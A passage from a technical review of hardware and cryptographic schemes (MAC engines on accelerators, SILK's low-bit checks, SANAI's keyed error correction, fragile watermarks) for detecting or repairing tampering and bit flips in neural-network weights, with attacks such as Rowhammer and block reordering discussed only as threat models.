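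Repeated alarms on one card are also suspicious. If each card averages one stray fault a year, the chance of a second within a day of the first is about 0.3%. In a fleet of 10,000 cards, that is roughly 27 cases a year, few enough for staff to investigate each one.

An attacker may want to trigger alarms because recovery makes the machine unavailable. Lin and colleagues write that recovering a cloud machine from an uncorrectable error can take up to 20 minutes. If an attacker resumed immediately after each recovery, an A6000 would be unavailable for up to a quarter of the time and an A5000 for up to half. Full reloads may also put the weights in different physical memory each time, so an attacker who can force them gets new chances for a sensitive weight to land on a weak cell.

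Repairing one segment takes much less time than a full reload, so the attacker gains less. After a second unexplained alarm, the operator should move the model to another card and keep other customers' programs off the old one until someone has examined it.

SILK locks a key after 64 failed checks to stop an attacker from guessing tags. Errors that ECC has corrected don't count towards this limit. An attacker could shut the model down by deliberately causing 64 failures, and Qi and colleagues leave denial of service out of their threat model. On a server, reaching the limit should move the traffic to a spare machine with freshly checked weights and a new key.

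## Can an accelerator verify weights as it reads them?

A periodic check reads every weight a second time, and a weight can still change between the checker's read and the model's. An accelerator, a chip that runs neural networks, can avoid both problems by checking the data that the computation fetches anyway. Several research designs do this with a circuit between the external memory and the chip's own memory that checks message authentication codes (MACs). Some slow the accelerator by less than 1%, but nearly all of the slowdown figures come from simulations.

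### The engine and its costs

The engine holds a secret key that never leaves the chip, and works like this:

1. While a model loads, the engine computes a tag for each segment and writes both to external memory.
2. When the computation needs a segment, the engine reads it together with its tag and computes the tag again.
3. If the tags match, the segment goes on to the arithmetic units. If they differ, the chip stops.

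These designs trust the chip and nothing outside it. They assume an attacker who can read, alter or replay anything in external memory.

The tags are the only extra traffic. An 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes, a common unit of memory transfer, adds 12.5%. For the 70 GB model on an 80 GB card, the tags would take up 8.75 GB, leaving little more than 1 GB for the conversation cache, and the limit would drop from 43 generation steps per second to 38. A 16-byte tag for every 8 KiB (8,192 bytes), which Qi and colleagues use for 4-bit weights in SILK, would add 0.2%, or 137 MB for this model.

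Caching the tags on the chip helps little. A 64-byte line of tags covers eight neighbouring 64-byte segments, and once the computation has passed them, it does not need those tags again until the next token. Every tag must therefore still cross the memory bus once per token. *Seculator* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2022) reports that nearly 35% of lookups missed in a simulated design with an 8 KB tag cache.

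Longer segments reduce the traffic but need more space on the chip. Under the rule of verify before use, the chip must hold a whole segment until its tag has passed. Suppose a card has 100 memory channels of 30 GB/s each, and each channel is reading a different segment:

| Segment | Tag | Extra traffic | Buffer space | Time to read one segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 8 bytes | 12.5% | 6.4 KB | 2 ns |
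| 512 bytes | 8 bytes | 1.6% | 51 KB | 17 ns |
| 1 KiB | 8 bytes | 0.8% | 102 KB | 34 ns |
| 8 KiB | 16 bytes | 0.2% | 0.8 MB | 0.27 µs |
| 1 MiB | 16 bytes | 0.0015% | 105 MB | 35 µs |

Segments of a few kilobytes look like the best compromise. Increasing the segment size from 8 KiB to 1 MiB saves only another 0.2% of traffic, and buffers for 1 MiB segments would need more space than an H100's caches have.

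Checking weights often adds no waiting time, because many accelerators fetch the next weights while they compute with the current ones. The verification engine can check the new weights during that time if it keeps up with the memory. Keeping up takes a lot of circuitry. *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) estimates the size of its engine from a GMAC core that processes about 1 GB/s and needs 16% as many logic cells as the accelerator it protects. The simulated memory delivers up to 21 GB/s, so an engine would need about 20 such cores to match it.

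Those cores run on an FPGA, and a dedicated chip would be much faster. A circuit that finishes one 16-byte GMAC multiplication per cycle at 1.5 GHz checks 24 GB/s, so about 125 of them could cover an H100's 3 TB/s memory bandwidth. By this rough estimate, the arithmetic would not be an obstacle for a large data-centre chip.

Long segments also waste bandwidth when the computation needs only part of one, because the engine has to read a whole segment to check it. Looking up one token in an embedding table with 4 KiB rows would fetch 8 KiB instead of 4 KiB. Designers therefore try to match the segment size to the amount of data the accelerator normally moves at once.

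### What a tag has to cover

If a MAC covers only the data, an attacker who can write to memory can copy a segment and its tag to another address, and the check there will pass. MGX, the design in the paper by Hua and colleagues, prevents this relocation by computing

tag = MAC(K, data ‖ address ‖ version)

The version number prevents replay. Suppose an operator replaces a model with a safer one at the same addresses and under the same key. Without a version number, an attacker who kept the old segments and tags could put them back, and every tag would match. If the engine checks tags using version 2, the old tags fail because they were computed with version 1. The engine must keep the current version number on the chip, or the attacker could restore the old number too. Using a new key for every load also prevents replay.

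An inline engine defeats the trick described earlier, in which an attacker shows a checker a clean copy of the weights, because the engine checks the reads that inference makes. But tying each tag to a physical address isn't quite enough on a GPU, where page tables translate the addresses that a program uses. An attacker who controls the page tables could point the reads for layer 7 at the physical memory that holds layer 3. Those weights have a valid tag for their physical address, so the check would pass and the model would use layer 3's weights for both layers.

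Each segment's tag should cover its layer number and its position within the layer, as well as its weights. The chip has to work out the expected layer number and position itself or receive them through a channel that an attacker cannot alter.

### Why weights need only one version number

A general-purpose processor has a harder task because programs can write to any address at any time. It needs a separate version number for each block of memory, and there are far too many to store on the chip. According to Hua and colleagues, Intel's SGX, which protects selected programs on a CPU, keeps a 56-bit version number for every 64 bytes, which adds 11% to storage.

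Once the version numbers are in external memory, an attacker can replay a block together with its tag and its version. The processor prevents this with an integrity tree, a hash tree over the version numbers whose root stays on the chip. To check one block, it may have to read a node on every level of the tree. In the tree that Hua and colleagues simulated, each node has eight children. Four levels cover 128 MB, six cover 8 GB, and an 80 GB card would need eight.

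With a 4 KB cache for tags and versions, this kind of protection added 29% to the memory traffic of four image classifiers and made inference 15% slower. The original SGX was also limited to protecting 128 to 256 MB, according to Shrivastava and Sarangi. Intel later moved to a server version that covers up to 512 GB, but it only encrypts the memory and no longer protects it against tampering or replay.

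The loader writes all the weights once and the model then only reads them, so they can share a single version number and need no tree. MGX keeps this number in one register and increases it whenever a new model is loaded. With the key, the address and this register, the engine can check a tag from untrusted memory without looking anything else up. Swapping one part of a model, such as an adapter, requires either a separate register for that part or new tags for the whole model.

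A network's intermediate results change constantly but in a regular order, so MGX can compute their version numbers instead of storing them. It joins the number of the current input to the number of the layer. For example, the results of layer 5 for the 17th input get the version "17, 5". If the layer number takes 8 of the version's 64 bits, no version repeats for 2^56 inputs.

The chip therefore needs a tree only for data whose version it can neither work out nor store. Language models come closer to this case than image classifiers, because the caches of different conversations grow at different speeds and the chip needs a record for each one. The weights are still easier to verify than the caches.

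### Designs that tag blocks

MGX uses an 8-byte tag for each kilobyte. Hua and colleagues simulated it with the circuits of an open-source FPGA accelerator and a model of DDR3 memory. In the simulation, MGX added 0.8% to the memory traffic on average, and inference took less than 1% longer.

*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) uses 512-byte blocks because its prototype accelerator writes 512 bytes at a time. It also works when the host computer is hostile. The chip hashes the weights and the user's input as they arrive, keeps a running hash of the host's instructions, and signs these hashes together with the hash of the output. The user can then verify that the answer came from those weights, which they could not do from a matching tag alone.

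The GuardNN team built an FPGA prototype with an overhead of at most 3.1%, but it encrypts memory without checking its integrity. They tested the integrity check in simulation and describe its overhead as small. Shrivastava and Sarangi also simulated GuardNN and found it 44% slower than an unprotected chip. They assumed 64-byte blocks and no tag cache, so every memory request required a separate tag request. They considered 512-byte blocks impractical because each layer may read the previous layer's results in a different order. This objection is weaker for weights, since the loader can arrange them in the order the computation will read them.

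SecureLoop, a 2023 tool by Lee and colleagues, searches for the block size and order of computation that work best together for a given network and accelerator, so its overhead depends on both. Qi and colleagues list it among the designs that verify data before use.

### Designs that tag whole layers

Securator, which Shrivastava and Sarangi first described under the name Seculator, avoids tag traffic by storing one tag per layer. Whenever the chip reads a 64-byte block B, it computes

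m = SHA-256(P ‖ L ‖ F ‖ V ‖ I ‖ B)

where P is a secret built into the chip, L is the layer, F the feature map (one channel of a layer's data), V the version and I the block's position. It XORs each m into a 256-bit register. Because XOR ignores order, the chip can read the blocks in any sequence and get the same total. It then compares the total with the expected one.

In simulation, Securator was 16% faster than TNPU, which tags every block and ran 22% slower than an unprotected chip. Securator was therefore roughly 10% slower than the unprotected chip.

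The chip can complete the total only after reading every block, and by then it has already computed with them. A language model layer is far too big to hold on the chip until it has been verified, so the accelerator has to keep results from leaving the chip until the check passes, a rule that SILK builds into its hardware.

An XOR total can also miss errors when the chip reads a block more than once. Two equal values cancel, so a block read twice contributes nothing to the total, whether it is correct or not. Shrivastava and Sarangi deal with this for the inputs of a layer by checking the first read of each block separately. They say little about weights, which need the same separate check against a total recorded at load time. Without it, a change present during both reads would go unnoticed.

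*SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses several levels of tags. Block tags feed into a layer tag, and a single model tag can cover all the weights. In simulations, SeDA added 0.12% to the memory traffic of a server chip and 0.03% to that of a phone chip, and slowed both by less than 1%. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, adds a level for tiles, the pieces into which an accelerator divides a layer.

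The 2026 paper also replaces SecureLoop's search with a simple rule for the block size. If one layer writes its results in strips 8 values wide and the next reads them in strips of 12 that overlap by 4, the rule sets the block width to the greatest common divisor of 8 − 4, 12 − 4 and 4, which is 4. Both kinds of strip then divide evenly into blocks, so the chip never has to read part of a block.

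The designs compare like this:

| Design | Data per tag | Simulated slowdown | When the check finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | 1 KB | under 1% | as each block arrives |
| GuardNN | 512 bytes | "small" | as each block arrives |
| SecureLoop | chosen by search | depends on the accelerator | before use |
| Securator | one layer | about 10% | after the layer |
| SeDA | one layer | under 1% | after the layer |
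| 2026 follow-up | a block, tile, layer or model | close to zero | between block and end of inference |

A model tag can be checked only at the end of an inference. For a language model this delay is short, because one pass through the weights produces one token. At 43 steps per second, the server could check within about 23 ms whether a token came from correct weights, and hold the token until then.

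Tags for a whole layer or model work only if the chip reads everything they cover. The chip normally reads only part of an embedding table or mixture-of-experts layer, so it would have to read the unused parts just to check the tag. I would use one tag per expert, one block tag per row or small group of rows in the embedding table, and layer tags only for the ordinary weight matrices.

### Why the order of the blocks matters

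The XOR total cannot detect reordered blocks if the block tags do not cover each block's position. For example, suppose a layer has four blocks whose tags, shortened to four bits, are 0110, 1011, 0001 and 1010. Their XOR is 0110. If an attacker swaps the second and fourth blocks, the chip computes the same four tags in a different order. The total is still 0110, so the check passes even though half of the weights are in the wrong place. Xuan and colleagues call this a re-permutation attack.

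The flaw is worse when the memory is unencrypted and a layer contains identical blocks. The tags of two identical blocks, such as two blocks of zeros, cancel. An attacker could replace both blocks with two copies of any other block, and those tags would cancel too.

The 2026 paper repairs the flaw by computing each block tag as

m = MAC(K, block ‖ address ‖ version ‖ layer ‖ index)

and then XORing the tags as before. In the example, the swapped blocks now get different tags because their positions have changed, say 0111 and 0010. The total becomes 0010 and the check fails.

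This repair is older than the 2026 paper. Xuan and colleagues had already used nearly the same formula in *SeDA*. Securator's formula also includes the layer, version and position, so the attack does not work against Securator as Shrivastava and Sarangi describe it. Even the XOR MACs that Bellare, Guérin and Rogaway proposed in 1995 number their blocks. The flaw is a mistake someone might make when simplifying these schemes, not a weakness of XOR totals themselves.

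A Rowhammer attacker can't move whole blocks, because Rowhammer flips individual bits. Moving blocks matters when an attacker can write to memory freely, and these designs exist to stop that kind of attacker.

### Encryption without a check

Some designs only encrypt the weights. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) proposes a decryption engine for devices such as phones and robots, where the processor and the accelerator share memory. Naskar's main concern is theft. On an NVIDIA Jetson board, he used ordinary administrator rights to copy all the weights of three models out of shared memory.

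Tessera encrypts every 64-byte line in counter mode, which XORs the data with a secret stream of bits. The engine derives the stream from the key and the line's address, so it can prepare the stream while the memory is still fetching the data. On three test machines, computing the stream took 4 to 17 ns, while a memory access took 39 to 72 ns. Naskar projects from these timings that Tessera would reach 98.4% of the full memory speed.

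However, Tessera does not protect against bit flips. Suppose the weight with code 5 from the first section, whose bits are 00000101, is encrypted with the secret stream bits 11010010. Memory then holds 11010111. If the top bit flips, memory holds 01010111, which decrypts to 10000101, or −123, the same value the flip would produce without encryption.

Naskar calls the missing integrity check a "security-critical gap". Elsewhere he writes that Tessera's access controls address Rowhammer, but access controls do not stop the bit flips it causes.

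As a remedy he suggests a MAC for each line, under an integrity tree, and leaves the design to future work. These additions would change the speed estimate a good deal. The MACs he names, GMAC and Poly1305, normally have 16-byte tags, which would add 25% to the traffic if each covered 64 bytes. The engine can generate the secret stream while it waits for memory, but it can't finish a MAC until the data arrive, so some of the MAC work would add delay. The tree seems unnecessary for weights, because a tag that covers the address and one version number prevents replay. With one tag per 4 KB and no tree, the extra traffic would be only 0.4%.

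### From simulation to hardware

None of these papers measures a complete integrity check on a physical accelerator:

- For MGX, Hua and colleagues simulated the accelerator and its memory.
- GuardNN runs on an FPGA, but without the integrity check.
- Shrivastava and Sarangi designed the circuits for Securator in detail and estimated their area, but measured speed in a simulator.
- The results for SeDA and its follow-up come from simulators.
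- Tessera has no chip, and Naskar calculated its speed from timings on ordinary processors.

Simulated overheads for the same scheme can differ a lot. Hua and colleagues report under 1% for MGX with 1 KB blocks. When Xuan and colleagues simulated a server chip using MGX with 512-byte blocks, it ran 4.28% slower than without protection, although the tags alone add only 1.6% to the traffic. They note that large blocks often do not line up with the pieces the accelerator reads.

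The simulated machines are also small. The server chip in both papers by Xuan and colleagues is modelled on Google's first TPU and has 20 GB/s of memory bandwidth, about 1/150 of an H100's. Most of the test networks are image classifiers or other small models, and many of their layers spend more time on arithmetic than on reading memory, so some of the tags can be read without slowing the network. A large language model that generates one token at a time spends most of its time reading weights, so nearly all the time spent reading tags would add to its running time. Tags that are 12.5% of the size of the weights would reduce its speed by about a ninth, while tags of 0.2% would have almost no effect.

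I know of no accelerator on sale whose maker documents a MAC check on every read of external memory. Naskar says NVIDIA's H100 encrypts its memory, but this conflicts with what Gu and colleagues found.

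## Can the check be stored inside the weights themselves?

An accelerator that checks weights in short blocks uses memory bandwidth to fetch a separate tag for each block. Some researchers avoid most of this traffic by hiding the check in the weights' lowest bits, which the chip reads anyway. A few hidden bits are enough to detect tampering anywhere in the model. Repairing damaged weights takes far more bits, so schemes that do so protect only part of a model.

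### Room in the lowest bits

Flipping the lowest bit of a quantized weight moves it by one quantization step. Rounding already introduces an error of up to half a step, so a few extra flips do little harm if the weights are chosen well. A weight of 2.45 steps rounds to code 2 (0010 in four bits), with an error of 0.45 steps. Flipping the lowest bit gives code 3 and raises the error only to 0.55. A weight of 3.45 steps rounds to code 3 (0011), also with an error of 0.45, but flipping its lowest bit gives code 2 and raises the error to 1.45.

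SILK, the accelerator design by Qi and colleagues, hides 36 bits in every 512 weights. The simplest method would be to overwrite the lowest bit of each of 36 fixed weights. This would change only about 18 of the 512 weights, because about half the bits would already be right by chance. Even that is too many for 4-bit weights, because their steps are coarse. On TinyLlama, a small language model, this method raised perplexity by 29.5%.

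SILK does better by choosing which weights to change. The reader does not need to know which ones changed, because the check is a set of equations over all the low bits:

H·z = c

Here z is the list of low bits, c is the check and H is a matrix of zeros and ones. Multiplying H by z XORs together the columns of H that correspond to the ones in z.

Suppose three weights store a two-bit check, and H has columns 10, 01 and 11. If the weights' low bits are 1, 0, 1, multiplying H by them gives 10 ⊕ 11 = 01. To store the check 10 instead, the embedder must change the result by 11. It can flip either the third bit or both the first and second, and it picks whichever harms the model less. The reader gets 10 in both cases.

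### The circular problem

Storing a tag in the weights it covers changes them, so the tag no longer matches. If the tag goes in fixed positions, the embedder can avoid this by computing it over all the other bits. But if embedding may change any of the 512 low bits, the tag cannot cover any of them, and only the 36 equations would protect them. Anyone who knew H could then change the low bits in a pattern e with H·e = 0 without the check detecting it. A CRC has the same weakness.

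SILK solves this by covering each group of low bits one step late. It divides 4-bit weights into units of 256 bytes. Each unit j has 64 bytes of low bits, z_j, and 192 bytes of upper bits, u_j. The embedder works like this:

1. It starts a chain from a secret 128-bit key and a header that identifies the segment and the data format.
2. For unit j, it mixes u_j and the previous unit's low bits, z_(j−1), into the chain. The chain then produces a 36-bit target, c_j.
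3. It chooses low bits z_j that satisfy H·z_j = c_j. The matrix H is also secret.
4. It moves on to unit j + 1, where z_j enters the chain.
5. After 32 units, or 8 KiB, it mixes in the last low bits and the number of units, and stores a 128-bit tag for the whole segment.

The chip repeats these steps when it reads the weights, except that in step 3 it compares H·z_j with c_j. One pass is enough. The final tag depends on every stored bit and is the only value that needs separate storage. Also storing a separate 4-byte tag for each unit would raise the extra weight traffic from 0.2% to 1.76%.

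The chain uses the mixing function of Ascon, a family of lightweight ciphers that NIST standardized in 2025. The standard Ascon modes produce only one tag per message, so SILK uses the function in a nonstandard construction. Its security therefore depends on a general analysis of such chains, which assumes the mixing function is ideal. An operator who may use only approved algorithms could not use SILK until a standard covers this construction.

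### Embedding during quantization

SILK embeds the checks while GPTQ, a common quantization method, is rounding the weights. GPTQ rounds a matrix column by column, adjusting the remaining columns to make up for the error so far. For each unit, SILK ranks the low bits by how much harm a flip would do and looks among the 96 least harmful for a set of flips that embeds the check. It then tries to improve that set in up to 40 steps. GPTQ compensates for the remaining error in later columns, as it does for any rounding error.

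The results on TinyLlama show how much each part contributes:

| Method | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Fixed bit positions | 29.5% |
| Chosen bits | 0.45% |
| Chosen bits, with compensation in later columns | 0.07% |

Qi and colleagues also tested 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The average rise in perplexity stayed below 0.4% for every model, and no single key raised it by more than 1%. With 8-bit weights, the rise was at most 0.02%. Accuracy on six benchmarks stayed within 1.4 percentage points of the unchecked models. This is a bigger difference than one would expect from the perplexity figures, although some of it may be noise.

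Embedding takes about twice as long as GPTQ alone, and the operator has to repeat it for every key. The operator therefore can't draw a fresh key at each load, which is easy with separate tags. Two machines with different keys also run slightly different weights, so their answers can differ even when nothing is wrong. Neither machine's weights match the hash the developer signed, so the operator has to trust the embedding tool, which handles both the key and the unprotected weights.

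### When the chip may use the data

To avoid buffering a whole segment until its tag has passed, SILK gives permission in three stages, which its designers call gates:

- **Release.** When a unit's own check passes, the unit waits in a buffer.
- **Confirm.** When the checks of the next N units have also passed, the unit may enter the computation.
- **Commit.** When the segment's tag matches, results that depend on the segment may leave the chip.

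The last units of a segment have too few units after them, so they wait for the tag.

Passing its own check is not enough for a unit to be used in the computation, because the check covers the unit's low bits only through the 36 equations. H is secret, but the embedder favors harmless flips, and which flips it makes may reveal something about H. When Qi and colleagues simulated an attacker who exploits this, the attacker gained up to nine bits, which at worst left the 36-bit check about as strong as a 27-bit one.

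The next unit's check removes this weakness. Any change to unit j, including its low bits, alters the chain before it produces the next target. Since 192 bits of the chain's state stay hidden, an attacker cannot predict that target even with full knowledge of H, and has to guess 36 bits. Each further unit adds another guess. With SILK's limit of 64 failed checks per key, the settings compare like this:

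| Units that must pass afterwards (N) | Chance that altered weights enter the computation | Buffer per data stream | Slowdown in the worst test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^−30 | 1 KiB | 2.4% |
| 2 | 2^−61 | 1.5 KiB | 3.2% |
| 4 | 2^−122 | 2.5 KiB | 4.6% |

Even with N = 1, altered weights that got through would still have to pass the segment tag before any result left the chip, and the chance of that is also about 2^−122. Until then they could affect only what happens on the chip, such as its timing or power use, and the threat model excludes side channels.

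A 2^−30 chance of a successful attack is too small to measure by experiment, so Qi and colleagues tested the chain with checks of 4 to 8 bits. The attacks succeeded about as often as the formula predicts. The figures for full-length checks rest on the mathematical analysis. In simulations of the circuit, tampered weights never produced any output, and the guard also stopped replayed and relocated data.

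### What SILK saves and what it costs

In a simulated pass over all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, SILK added 0.41% to the running time. A guard with separate 4-byte tags for each 256-byte block, plus the same segment tags, added 1.95%. With 512-byte blocks, that guard added 1.19%.

SILK's guard needs 28% more logic than the guard with separate tags. Including its buffers, it takes up about a quarter as much area as the small accelerator it protects. At the strictest setting, its slowdown in the worst test was 4.6%, compared with 3.1% for a simpler design that stores one tag per 8 KiB and waits for it. However, the simpler design needs 32 KiB of buffer per stream, while SILK needs 2.5 KiB. SILK therefore suits small chips with little memory of their own. A data-centre GPU has room for the larger buffers, so ordinary tags look like the simpler choice there.

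The chain also makes scattered reads slow, because it always starts at the beginning of a segment. To check 512 bytes at a random position, the chip transfers 8.7 times as much data as it needs and takes 5.3 times as long as it would with a separate 8-byte tag for every 256 bytes. Separate tags are therefore better for a large embedding table, where each token needs a single row.

All of these times come from circuit-level simulations, and nobody has built the chip. The simulated guard handles 4 to 16 bytes per clock cycle, or 2.4 to 9.6 GB/s at the 600 MHz assumed in the area and power estimates. Qi and colleagues have not confirmed that their Ascon circuit can run fast enough to reach 9.6 GB/s. An H100 would need more than 300 such guards to cover its memory bandwidth.

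SILK also protects the intermediate results that the chip writes to external memory while it runs. The chip cannot requantize these, so it uses codes that the number format leaves unused. If a format uses only the codes −127 to 127, the code −128 can serve as a second way to write zero, and each zero can then carry one hidden bit without changing any value. When a unit has too few zeros, the chip overwrites low bits at positions chosen in advance. On a test of school mathematics problems, this reduced accuracy by 0.4 points for 8-bit conversation caches, within the margin of error. Two methods with fixed positions reduced it by 3.6 and 9.1 points.

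### Hiding error correction instead

When a check fails in SILK, the computation only stops, and the server then needs a clean copy of the weights. Other schemes store the parity bits of an error-correcting code in the weights, so that software can repair the damage. Lee and Yang's *Value-aware Parity Insertion ECC for Fault-tolerant Deep Neural Network* (2022) reports that image classifiers tolerated, on average, 15 times the error rate they did with an earlier in-place code. E3-CODE, a 2026 design, optimizes where the parity goes. According to Rahaman and colleagues, its stronger version kept 94% of the original accuracy when bursts of errors corrupted 6% of the bits. Neither scheme uses a key, so anyone who can read the weights can also read the parity.

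SANAI, their own scheme, adds a key and moves the parity away from the weights it protects:

1. It flips 2% of the bits in one layer at a time and ranks the layers by how much accuracy drops. (For attacks on language models, it ranks layers by gradients, as described earlier.)
2. In the most sensitive layers, it takes the top three or four bits of each weight and groups them into messages of 48 bits. It adds 88 parity bits to each message to form a codeword, in which the code can repair up to 12 wrong bits.
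3. A secret key determines which weights share a codeword, so neighbouring weights usually end up in different ones. This is keyed interleaving.
4. It hides the parity in the low bits of the less sensitive layers, called carriers, and scrambles it with the key.

The parity takes up a lot of room. SILK hides 0.07 bits per weight, while SANAI needs 5.5 bits for each weight whose top three bits it protects. Each carrier weight holds five bits. If ρ is the protected share of the model, the parity fits only if

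5.5·ρ ≤ 5·(1 − ρ)

so ρ can be at most 48%. The language-model tests protect four bits per weight, which needs 7.3 parity bits and lowers the limit to about 41%. SANAI can go beyond these limits only by storing some of the parity in the protected layers themselves. Weights with only four bits have too little room for the scheme.

A carrier weight that gives up five of its eight bits keeps only three. Rahaman and colleagues write that each carrier moves by at most one low-bit step. That can be true with one hidden bit, but with five, a weight may move 16 steps from its original value. They nevertheless report that protected classifiers of small images matched the unprotected ones to two decimals when there were no errors. More than half of the model's weights can be carriers, so this result needs an independent test.

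### The 500-flip test

Rahaman and colleagues tested the interleaving on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They chose 500 bits to flip using progressive bit search, the attack also used to test HASHTAG. For this test they protected 10% of the weights with a lighter code that repairs up to four wrong bits among 24 weights.

When neighbouring weights shared a codeword, 500 flips left 22 codewords with more than four errors, and the worst had 14. Accuracy fell to 10.1%, no better than guessing. With keyed interleaving, the same flips put at most three errors in any codeword, and accuracy was 94.9% after repair.

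The method worked less well on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. The code repaired every damaged codeword in ResNet-18, but flips in the unprotected 90% of the weights still reduced accuracy to 1.5%. With protection, accuracy was 75.4% after 100 flips and 50.6% after 250. Even on CIFAR-10 with the stronger code, the compact networks MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 reached only 64.1% and 10.3% accuracy.

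This attack chose its flips without regard to SANAI. An attacker who knows the scheme can target the layers it leaves unprotected, as with HASHTAG. One result shows how much damage that could do. Ten flips cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, from 71% to 27%, about the level of guessing. Protecting 10% or 20% of the model made no difference because the damaged layer was outside the protected part. Protecting 30% covered that layer and allowed a complete repair.

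Rahaman and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the code, but only against protected layers. If the attacker flips only sign bits there, the strong code corrects every error, because each codeword covers 12 weights, with one sign bit each, and can repair 12 errors. To get past the code, the attacker has to flip a second bit in some of the weights. Without interleaving, it took about 600 well-placed errors to match the damage that 26 flips did to the unprotected Qwen2-0.5B. With interleaving, 1,300 errors by an attacker who lacked the key did no lasting damage.

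### Do errors spare the carriers?

Most of SANAI's results assume that errors occur only in the protected layers, not in the layers carrying the parity. Rahaman and colleagues consider this realistic for Rowhammer and for memory running at low voltage. It is a strong assumption for low-voltage memory, where weak cells can cause errors in any layer unless the designer lowers the voltage only for certain layers.

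The assumption matters because most of each codeword is parity. If 12% of the bits are wrong, the 48 message bits contain about six errors on average, and the code can correct up to 12. The whole codeword, including parity, has more than 120 bits and about 15 errors, so most codewords should be uncorrectable.

In the one test with errors in the carriers too, ResNet-18 still reached 89.3% on CIFAR-10 with 12% of all bits wrong, compared with 93.1% when the carriers were clean. That is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic, especially as the errors in the carriers' own upper bits stayed uncorrected. The closest evidence for language models is less encouraging. In runs where part of the parity was in layers that had errors, Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score fell from 77.9% to 51.9% when 6% of the bits were wrong.

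Rowhammer's error rate is much lower, with only about 0.005% of the bits flipped on the most vulnerable card in the GPUThor experiments. At that rate, stray flips would hardly ever ruin a codeword, and an attacker without the key cannot tell which parity bits belong to which weights. Against Rowhammer, the unprotected layers are a bigger problem than damaged parity.

### The small hardware checker

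Rahaman and colleagues also designed a checking circuit that adds only 0.41% to the area of a small accelerator. For every 16 weights, it computes 14 parity bits and compares them with those stored in the lowest bits of 14 of the weights. It detects any pattern of up to four flips in the bits it covers and leaves the repair to software. The circuit causes no delay because it never holds data back, but the accelerator may already have computed with a damaged weight when the alarm comes, so the circuit does not satisfy verify before use.

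The circuit scrambles its parity with a secret stream of bits, but it is still not a MAC because, like an encrypted CRC, it misses the same flip patterns whatever the secret is. The smallest of these patterns have five flips within one block of 16 weights. Even three flips so close together were very rare in the GPUThor experiments.

The reported area comes from a design tool and applies to an accelerator that keeps all 140,384 of its weights on the chip. Rahaman and colleagues did not measure the circuit with a language model or with weights in external memory.

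### Detecting any change or repairing a few

SILK and SANAI both hide keyed data in low bits, but their guarantees are quite different:

| | SILK | SANAI (software) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | authentication | error correction |
| What it covers | every bit of every weight | the top bits of chosen layers |
| Hidden bits per protected weight | 0.07 | 5.5 to 7.3 |
| Many flips at once | detects them | repairs up to a fixed number per codeword |
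| After an error | rejects the data | restores the weights |
| Bound on forgery | about 2^−122 per key | none |

Authentication can use short checks because it only has to detect whether anything changed. An error-correcting code also has to locate the wrong bits, and it can misidentify them. A weight-repairing version of Rahaman and colleagues' circuit wrote wrong values, without raising an alarm, in 44% to 47% of the blocks that had more errors than it could handle. A stronger code in software, given one error more than it could correct, flagged 96.9% of cases and miscorrected the other 3.1%. Rahaman and colleagues describe the key as a light form of access control and do not claim a cryptographic guarantee.

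Error correction and authentication can work together if the system repairs the weights first and then authenticates them, because a miscorrected segment would fail authentication. *Synergy* (2018), a memory design that Qi and colleagues cite, combines them this way, with MACs stored beside the data and separate parity for repairs.

A server with a signed copy of the model on disk has little need for hidden error correction, because it can reload the damaged segment. Correction is more useful on a device that cannot fetch a clean copy, or in memory so unreliable that reloading would never end.

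### Fragile watermarks

Researchers have also hidden marks in weights that break when someone modifies the model. *DeepiSign* (2021) writes secret bits into the two lowest bits of scaled coefficients at scrambled positions. *Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes an earlier scheme that fills the 12 lowest bits of each parameter. In tests, that scheme detected all tampering, located it to within a block and partly restored the model's performance. It suits high-precision weights, since an 8-bit weight has fewer than 12 bits.

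Some watermarks are reversible, so the owner can remove them and recover the original weights. In *Reversible Quantization Index Modulation for Static Deep Neural Network Watermarking* (2023), the owner detects tampering by comparing the restored weights with the originals. An owner who still has the originals could compare hashes instead, without changing the model.

Other methods leave the weights unchanged and test the model with special inputs whose outputs change if someone retrains it. *Neural network fragile watermarking with no model performance degradation* (2022) uses this approach, which lets a customer check a model remotely without seeing its weights. These methods mainly address tampering between the developer and the user. A server could repeat the test during inference, but, like LM-Fix's fixed test input, it would miss any bit flip that does not change the tested outputs.
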